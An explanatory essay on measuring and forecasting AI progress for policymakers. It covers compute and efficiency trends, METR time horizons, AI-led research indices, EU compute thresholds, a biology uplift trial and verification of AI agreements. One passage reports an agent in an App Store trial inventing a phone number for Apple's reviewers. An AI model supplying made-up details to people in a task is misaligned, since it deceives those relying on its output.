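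Governments can save some time by deciding in advance how they would respond to a particular event. Hernandez gave the example of Allan Dafoe, who had resolved to start working on AI policy once AI beat people at the board game Go. Koehler worried that by then the achievement might seem less impressive than expected. Hernandez replied that without a commitment, people tend to believe they expected whatever happens all along. He suggested treating such plans as 80% or 90% commitments, which leaves room to reconsider.

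Some officials are unable or unwilling to state a threshold. If a minister names an acceptable chance of catastrophe, opponents will quote it at the next election. A researcher can help by reporting what the results would imply at several thresholds. For example, they might support testing for anyone who would act at a 10% chance of catastrophe, but not for anyone who would wait until 30%. The minister can then apply her own threshold without disclosing it.

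Policymakers can misunderstand even a timely and relevant answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, warns that accurate forecasts are of no use when this happens. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US military chiefs gave the plan a "fair chance" of success, by which they meant less than even odds, but President Kennedy took the phrase to be more encouraging. A number would have avoided this confusion, though it would not have shown Kennedy how much of the estimate was evidence and how much was guesswork.

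Some disputes that sound technical are really about values. The essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published on the website AI as Normal Technology, argues that a government needs a stronger justification for measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures. Two officials could agree on every number in the invented example and still disagree about testing because one accepts this view and the other does not. Another study of AI capabilities would not settle their disagreement, and commissioning one might only postpone it.

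### Do narrow questions miss what policy needs?

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in April 2025, is a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan predicted that AI would change the economy gradually over decades, because AI systems have to learn much of what they need from use in real organisations. Cotra feared that companies might use AI mainly to speed up their own AI research, and that the rest of the world would get only a few years' notice of the results.

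Narayanan complained that AI forecasters concentrate on questions with a clear yes or no answer. He saw good reasons for this, but thought it made the questions extremely narrow. He thought the claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development could be tested, even though no forecasting platform could settle it. He proposed setting out competing worldviews, listing the indicators and predictions that follow from each, gathering data, and using human judgement to assess which worldview fits better.

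Cotra asked Narayanan which observations would distinguish his worldview from hers, and he gave several. He said it would be very convincing if a small team built an agent reliable enough to handle shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his view a lot if a general personal assistant worked well out of the box within a year or two. These tests are fairly narrow, but each bears on a broad claim that both had stated.

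She then asked whether Narayanan would support a pause in AI development if an experiment showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. This was close to Hernandez's question about thresholds. Narayanan preferred to tighten controls on the materials, and hoped that earlier tests would have given some warning. When she pressed him, he said that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. His answers would have given a researcher a much better idea of which experiment might change his mind.

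They disagreed about whether to restrict openly released models before such evidence exists. Narayanan doubted that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. He also said that this comparison did not give the full picture, because governments lose legitimacy when they restrict freedom over speculative risks. He wanted anyone calling for intervention to propose a continuous, real-world measure that people could track as a danger grew. That request is reasonable if dangers grow gradually, but Cotra's main worry was that they might not, in which case the measure could look reassuring until it was too late to act.

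Cotra's later record offers some support for Narayanan's complaint about narrow questions. In January 2026 she predicted how AI would do on ten practical tests by the end of the year, and that August she scored her predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had already solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They were still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure about a child's birthday party. She noted that she had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A policymaker who followed only milestones like these could therefore overestimate AI's progress.

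Broad tests have a different weakness: the people who write them can explain away almost any result. Narayanan and his co-author describe their central claim as very weak, in that it only asks people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They say this in a guide on AI as Normal Technology, the website Narayanan runs with Sayash Kapoor. It is hard to say what would refute such a claim. A list of indicators written in advance would make it harder for either side to reinterpret the results, and a yes-or-no question would make it harder still.

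Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators have since tried to study capabilities that benchmarks miss, by giving an agent one long real-world task and closely examining what it does. In their first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers and forgot where its login details were. One of these mistakes required a human to step in. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to building and submitting the app. The researchers warned Apple that it might soon receive thousands of automated submissions, which is the sort of finding a regulator could act on.

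One successful attempt doesn't establish a success rate, however, and such trials are easy to oversell. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run, so nobody outside the company could check how much the agents had copied from existing systems.

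A narrow question works better for a decision with a known threshold, like the one about testing, provided someone has checked that the answer could change the decision. Choosing a general approach to AI calls for something closer to Narayanan's set of indicators, including some that are awkward to measure. He and Cotra agreed on at least one candidate indicator, the extent to which AI companies let their own systems make decisions and manage money internally. Narayanan said that evidence of rapid change there would substantially alter his views, but Cotra doubted that anyone outside the companies would see it.

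## How did "how fast will AI improve?" become a research programme?

On 18 April 2018 Jack Clark, then in charge of strategy and communications at OpenAI, asked a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives to have the government measure AI progress itself. He argued that the rate of progress sets the conditions in which governments make policy. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) listed several gaps in the evidence. Companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, and robotics researchers had no standard settings in which to compare machines. There was little information about where governments and businesses were using AI, or whether it was ready for work such as health care.

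Clark wanted more prize competitions and long-term funding for measurement and forecasting. He thought one agency might take the lead, and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for the US government between 1972 and 1995.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional rate for computer chips known as Moore's law, it would have grown only about sevenfold.

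OpenAI estimated in two ways how many additions and multiplications it took to train a model. When a paper described the model fully, the researchers multiplied the operations needed for each training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of full speed. For AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in 2012, the first method gives about 470 quadrillion operations and the second about 500 quadrillion. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure 300,000-fold growth.

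The trend was a poor basis for a long forecast. Carey (2018) objected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that training runs growing this quickly would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI had also written that cost would eventually limit the growth. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. If chips got no cheaper, a $5 million run that grew tenfold each year would cost more than $1 trillion within six years. In a podcast interview, *How quickly is AI advancing?* (Greenberg, 2023), Danny Hernandez, who had worked on OpenAI's study, said he thought spending on the largest models was growing two- to fourfold a year, down from perhaps eightfold. He warned that much of the information was private.

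### Did Congress have anything to do with it?

The timing suggests a connection between the testimony and the study, but little else does. Clark did not mention the growth of training computation to Congress. OpenAI's graph covered 15 systems, and the researchers checked most of their estimates with the people who had built those systems, which would have been hard to do from scratch in four weeks.

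Hernandez gave Koehler and colleagues a different account of how he came to the subject. He said he started thinking about forecasting AI progress while advising Open Philanthropy, which was particularly interested in it. He then moved to OpenAI, partly because forecasters need access to experts, and this study was his first project there. He hoped measurements would help politicians and researchers who were talking past each other. He also said his colleagues were mostly former physicists, and that "physicists just want to understand things."

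So policymakers were part of the intended audience, but the known motives were those of a grant-maker and a company. There is no sign that an official asked how fast training computation was growing.

Clark was involved in both events. He gave the testimony, and OpenAI thanked him for helping with the post, which argued that responsible policymaking requires foresight. In a later addendum, OpenAI recommended more public funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming so expensive, and noted that it had already asked Congress for this. Clark's testimony had included a request for more funded PhD places, so OpenAI was recommending help for universities before it published the graph. This looks like what later writers, drawing on Weiss, describe as using research to justify a position, although here the researchers themselves used it that way.

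The study is not an example of a government question shaping a research agenda, because Clark and his colleagues were trying to create demand for the research among policymakers while they supplied it. This was not improper, and Clark had asked for the government to do the measuring, which would have reduced its dependence on companies like his.

The graph did reach people who advise governments. CSET, the Georgetown centre that ran the Foretell platform, discussed the trend in a policy report, also called *AI and Compute*, that examined how much longer computing power could drive AI progress. Lawmakers later used the amount of training computation to decide which models a rule covers, as in the EU's AI Act.

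Hernandez thought the graph had one clear implication for governments: university researchers needed far more computing power to check what companies claimed. He was much less certain what it implied about the speed of AI progress. He told Koehler and colleagues that it had made him expect slightly faster progress, and that the measurement belonged in people's arguments, though it wasn't clear where. The graph shows how fast one ingredient of AI is growing, but a minister would also need to know what the resulting models can do.

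### Getting the same result with less computation

Hernandez found his next question in what the first study had left out. OpenAI attributes progress in AI to more computation, more data and better algorithms. He had measured computation, so most of his remaining uncertainty was about data and algorithms.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared algorithms by how much computation they needed to reach the same result. They trained well-known image-recognition models from the years after AlexNet and counted the training operations each one used to match AlexNet's accuracy. A model reached that level when its top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images.

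By 2019 the most efficient model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The podcast by Koehler and colleagues gives the improvement as 25-fold, which was the best result up to 2018. The paper includes both figures, but it uses the 25-fold one to combine the two studies. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more computation in 2018 than in 2012, and multiplying that by the 25-fold efficiency gain gives an effective increase of 7.5 million times. Hernandez and Brown described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest.

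The 44-fold figure depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the improvement would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the way the newer models learned early in training, which often raised their measured efficiency two to four times.

Other evidence suggests that 44-fold is too low. In machine translation, researchers matched an earlier system with 61 times less computation after only three years. The method also misses the gain from reaching a capability for the first time, which Hernandez and Brown thought might be a factor of 100 or more. Hernandez told Greenberg in 2023 that later work on image recognition suggested that efficiency doubled every nine to 12 months.

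This study bears on who will be able to afford a given capability, a question ministers do ask. If the 16-month rate held, a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1.25 million four years later, even without cheaper chips. In *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, Hernandez and Brown suggested that policymakers could use such trends to judge how the cost of deploying AI will change. They declined to predict whether the trend would continue. Their method also works only once a capability exists, so governments cannot use it to anticipate a new one.

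Epoch AI, a research institute founded in 2022, now does this kind of measurement regularly and maintains public data on the computation, cost and performance of AI models. Its researchers collected data on many more training runs than OpenAI had, and found that the computation used in training had doubled about every six months since 2010, much more slowly than in OpenAI's study.

Epoch also combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which suggests that progress accelerated once and has been steady since. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in a 2026 policy report that Epoch's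 data showed no recent acceleration as of August. Anthropic, however, placed its recent Mythos models above the previous trend, based on its own benchmarking.

An index like this helps a government tell whether progress is speeding up. It is less useful to a minister who wants to know what an AI system will be able to do once it scores 15 points higher.

### Measuring AI in human working time

METR, the nonprofit whose Chris Painter asked the Senate for more public reporting, expresses AI progress in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR calculates it as follows:

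1. It assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. The current set has 228, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They include 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five larger research-engineering tasks, and 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
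3. It has an AI agent try every task six times, and staff check the results for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as:

*P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))*

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *P(t)* is the agent's chance of completing it, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is a positive number that sets how steeply the chance falls. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero, so the chance is one half.

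Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and *β* is 0.8. The curve gives it an 80% chance of success on a task of about 36 minutes, 69% on a one-hour task and 31% on a four-hour task. A company could honestly say the agent can do two-hour tasks, but a buyer who needs it to succeed four times out of five can rely on it only for tasks of about 36 minutes or less. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* also points out this gap. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons, but not one for 99% reliability, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

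In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 110 minutes. The length of task that leading models could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. If the trend continued and applied to real work, within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

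METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of these figures. The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the agent works, and an agent usually finishes its successful tasks several times faster than a person. A 50% success rate is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

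The human times also come from people who are new to the problem. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, since someone who knows the system would finish sooner. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can grade them, and AI training by trial and error works best on tasks like these. When METR judged agents' work more broadly, the agents performed substantially worse.

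The minister who wants to know about benefits caseworkers can learn from the horizon that a certain kind of ability is growing quickly, but not whether a benefits office could or would rely on it. An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a caseworker's full day of work, because caseworkers know their office's history, talk to distressed people and make judgements that no program can grade.

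As far as the published account shows, METR did not design the measure at a government's request. It prioritises evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, which policymakers also care about. Hours of work are also much easier to explain to a minister than points on an index.

### How the trend changed in 2026

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed. The revision, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimated time horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models had not changed, so the apparent acceleration came entirely from changes in METR's testing. The new version may well be more accurate, but the size of the changes shows how much the trend depends on the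 choice of tasks.

It also depends on the starting date. In the same January release, METR gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The table applies three of METR's estimates to o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and counts a working month as 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Period METR used | When the 50% horizon would reach one working month |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | Since 2019 | Early 2029 |
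| 131 days | Since 2023 | August 2027 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | November 2026 |

A government planning a four-year programme has good reason to care which row is right. IFP gave its policy readers only the seven-month figure, which is accurate for the full period but the slowest of the three. Other estimates published in 2026 are close to the middle row. The UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic wrote in June that task length was doubling roughly every four months.

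Some readers expected the fastest rate to be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizable share of spending on computation, presumably because a company can multiply a small part of its budget much faster than the whole.

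In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In October the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) published a deeper criticism, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount, and found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

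This matters for the trend because leading models passed through the easy stretch fairly recently. In METR's January table, the horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Some of that growth may reflect the shape of METR's scale more than the models' improvement. Nguyen and Fithian cast less doubt on growth since then, because they found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes.

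The tests can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The chart can still show that a new model's horizon exceeds 16 hours, but not whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, which is what a government now most needs to learn from it.

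Adding longer tasks is expensive. To get three successful human attempts at a month-long task, METR would have to pay for about 500 hours of skilled work, plus the time of everyone who failed, and it would need many such tasks. By the time the results were ready, those tasks might also be too easy for the leading models.

### Measuring how much AI research AI does

If AI speeds up AI research as much as Cotra feared, extrapolating past trends will underestimate future progress. AI companies have the best evidence on the size of this speedup, and in 2026 they began to publish some of it.

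In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead". The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising the work. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A Claude model may rate Claude too generously or too harshly, and outsiders cannot check the ratings against the underlying work. If the rating model changed between measurements, that might account for some of the increase.

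Even an accurate share would not be enough to work out how much faster research is going. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time research takes, the tasks must be done one after another, and AI now does its part instantly. The work would then take 74% as long as before, so research would go about 35% faster. The gain would be smaller if people were already waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. It could be larger if AI also helped with the other 74%, or allowed people to do research they previously had no time for.

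OpenAI measures effort instead. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). That figure shows how heavily its researchers use agents, but a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as a day spent on a breakthrough. OpenAI also announced that, by its own measures, it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can choose its own questions and needs less supervision.

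Experiments can test ability more directly than records of use can. IFP describes one in which Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. Two people are a small comparison group, and Anthropic ran the experiment itself. The result is still better evidence of ability than the amount of code AI writes, because the models had to propose and test hypotheses.

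IFP also reports a simple METR model, which forecasts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. IFP concludes that there is real evidence of progress towards full automation, but that it is less clear how much faster AI would then improve. This seems right, because the companies' figures measure how much research work AI is taking over, while a policymaker deciding whether to prepare for a sudden acceleration needs to know what that work produces.

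### Asking experts for a date

Forecasting panels estimate dates directly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

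The three dates a minister might hear describe different events. OpenAI's 2028 is a company target for an automated researcher, the 2032 from METR's model is for nearly all AI research tasks, and the expert panel's 2050 is for every mainly non-physical occupation. A minister who misses these differences could decide that nobody knows anything. AI could automate AI research in 2032 and still be worse than a good lawyer or manager, at least for a while. The minister needs a separate forecast for caseworkers, because AI could take over their work long before it can do every other desk job.

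The panel's record gives some reason to suspect that its dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results do not show that the experts are equally wrong about occupations, where adoption and reliability matter more. A minister might reasonably assume an earlier date than the panel's, but nobody has measured how much earlier it should be.

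### What governments have done with the measurements

The clearest official use of this research comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It used METR's time horizons alongside its own tests to estimate how quickly AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing. This shows that a government adopted a measure researchers had already designed, but not that the result changed a minister's decision.

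In the United States, the research has mostly informed people who want the government to act. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP examined the letter's claims using time horizons, company experiments and Epoch's index, and found that American policymakers are "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" the changes. It proposed that companies disclose more and recommended giving CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, at least $84 million a year. Clark had suggested in 2018 that NIST do much the same work.

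## Which other policy questions have produced technical research?

Most research on the speed of AI progress began with researchers who hoped governments would take an interest. By contrast, officials in Washington and Brussels put compute thresholds into their rules in late 2023, and researchers then spent two years working out how to measure compute, what to count and how long the thresholds would stay useful. Two other questions have led to technical work that governments have found harder to use: whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, and whether anyone could verify compliance with an agreement to slow AI down.

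### Which models should a rule cover?

A law that requires safety tests has to specify who must run them. Covering every AI model would burden universities and small companies for little benefit, but if the law covered only dangerous models, every model would need testing first to find out which ones are dangerous. The drafters needed a quick way to identify which models to examine more closely, preferably before release.

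In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for counting the operations a developer uses in training. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a cloud provider could check it without seeing trade secrets. More computation also costs more, so a threshold mostly spares small companies.

However, training computation is a poor measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to its risks, and that training computation is an even less direct one. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted regulators to use training computation only as a first filter, and to choose safeguards based on tests of the model. The EU's AI Act allows for this, because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic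 risk.

For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

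Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates the same total, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Another way to estimate training compute is to start from the number of chips and the training time, as OpenAI did when a paper left out the details of a model. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At a third of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 16 weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in an annex to its guidelines for developers. A regulator who doubts a declared figure can check whether the two estimates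 roughly agree.

The US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. The European Commission says the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which cost tens of millions of euros to train. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the leading models fell between the two thresholds, so the EU's covered a handful of existing models, probably including GPT-4. The American threshold probably covered none of them and would have applied to the next generation.

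No experiment has shown that danger begins at either figure. A regulator worried about existing models has reason to choose the lower one, and a regulator who mainly wants warning of surprises can choose the higher.

### What counts towards the threshold?

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used in training, and one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total. Some cases are still difficult. For example, if a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, someone has to decide how much of the large model's computation counts towards the small one's total.

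In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computation used in the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and the known relationship between computation and performance was based on the main run. Companies then released "reasoning" models, whose abilities depend more on later training and on the computation used when answering.

From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts to work on questions like these, working closely with the AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act. Heim co-wrote a report from the pool, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, and the advice had changed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to setting the released model's parameters. They said they would probably have given different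 advice a year earlier. They also had little data, since DeepSeek was the only company that had described in detail how it trained a reasoning model.

A policy question shaped research much more clearly here than in OpenAI's study of training computation. Legislators created the question, a public body recruited researchers to answer it, and the European Commission (2025) says their work informed its July 2025 guidelines. But outsiders cannot easily tell which passages of the guidelines the researchers changed.

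The consultation draft of the guidelines suggested 10²² operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final version raised this to 10²³. A company that modifies someone else's model may also take on a developer's duties. The indicative test, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the Llama model above, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which very few companies could afford.

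### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A training-computation threshold set in 2023 can become both too strict and too lax. If training computation keeps doubling every six months, the rate Epoch found, the largest training runs will be 64 times bigger in three years, and a threshold that once covered only the leading models will also cover many that are well behind them. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that requirement halves every year, then after three years a developer can match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations by using about 1.3 × 10²⁴, and stay below the threshold.

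Lowering the threshold would keep it tied to the same level of ability, but it would cover start-ups and academics as training became cheaper. Raising it would exempt them, but it would also exempt models that regulators had considered worrying. Erben and colleagues suggest using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of ability. That is workable, but it only makes sense if the newest models are the main concern. A model that could help a criminal in 2024 can still do so after bigger ones appear, unless society has improved its defences.

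Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model use more computation when it answers, called inference-time computation. The model might reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a system that does this might need only 10²⁴ training operations for a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. The paper compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

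*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that greater use of computation at inference could make thresholds based on training computation ineffective. It also noted that many inference techniques stop helping after a point, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference computation might waste most of it. One fix it suggested is to keep a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of inference.

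Another option is to count all computation, including what a model uses after release. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers making cloud companies responsible for tracking this computation, but notes that they would have to learn something about its purpose. That would intrude on customers far more than a rule covering a few very large training runs.

The American order was revoked in January 2025, but California's disclosure law of that year also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models and order corrections (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems left these developers' duties in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into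 Force*.

Updating the threshold has been slower. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans the following month. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were likely to pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the coming months. The Commission can amend the figure without a new law and has had expert advice on how to do it, so more research would probably not have sped this up. One reason not to change the figure often is that companies want to know which rules will apply before they start a training run.

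### Does AI help novices make biological weapons?

Governments and AI companies both describe this as one of the most important risks to study. Leading models outperform experts on written biology tests, but such benchmarks cannot settle how much the models would help a novice, who may not know what to ask, notice wrong answers, or have the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Researchers therefore test the policy question with experiments called uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from AI.

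*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that stood in for skills an attacker would need.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could do, not how well companies restricted them. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

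The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other results favour AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely).

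Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and over the eight weeks the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them. For a beginner in 2025, watching someone else do the work may have been more useful than reading instructions.

### Why the trial leaves the question open

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%, which were also much higher than the trial found. Because so few novices finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

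By the time the paper came out in February 2026, developers had also released successors to the models participants began with, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. IFP reports that current models significantly outperform human virologists on written questions about solving laboratory problems. Hong and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that such scores carry over to a beginner's work. But the gap between test scores and beginners' results may be different for newer models than it was in 2025, and only another trial could measure it.

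The result depends on the participants as much as on the models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and someone with more practice might have got more help from it. An attacker could also have some scientific training or keep trying for longer than eight weeks. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so even those who finished the sequence had not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk."

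The conclusion a government should draw depends on how large an increase in novices' success would lead it to act. A government that would act only if AI tripled their success could take some reassurance about mid-2025 models, since the estimated range stops below a tripling, but one that would act on a 50% increase learned very little. Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much uplift would be meaningful.

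It is hard to point to a government decision that the trial changed. Anthropic had already added protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the trial began, because it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help. The trial could not have ruled that out either. Governments share this concern, but the trial's named funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of work on biological security. Hong and colleagues consulted both funders on the design but kept control of it.

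A repeat of the study could learn more from the same number of people if its main measure were how far each participant got through the steps. Only nine completed the core sequence, but almost every participant provides some information on this measure.

### Could anyone check an agreement to slow AI down?

Governments are reluctant to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same. Researchers began working on this problem before any government was negotiating such limits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or a secret data centre. Some need little or no help from the suspected country, while others need its permission or rules about AI chips.

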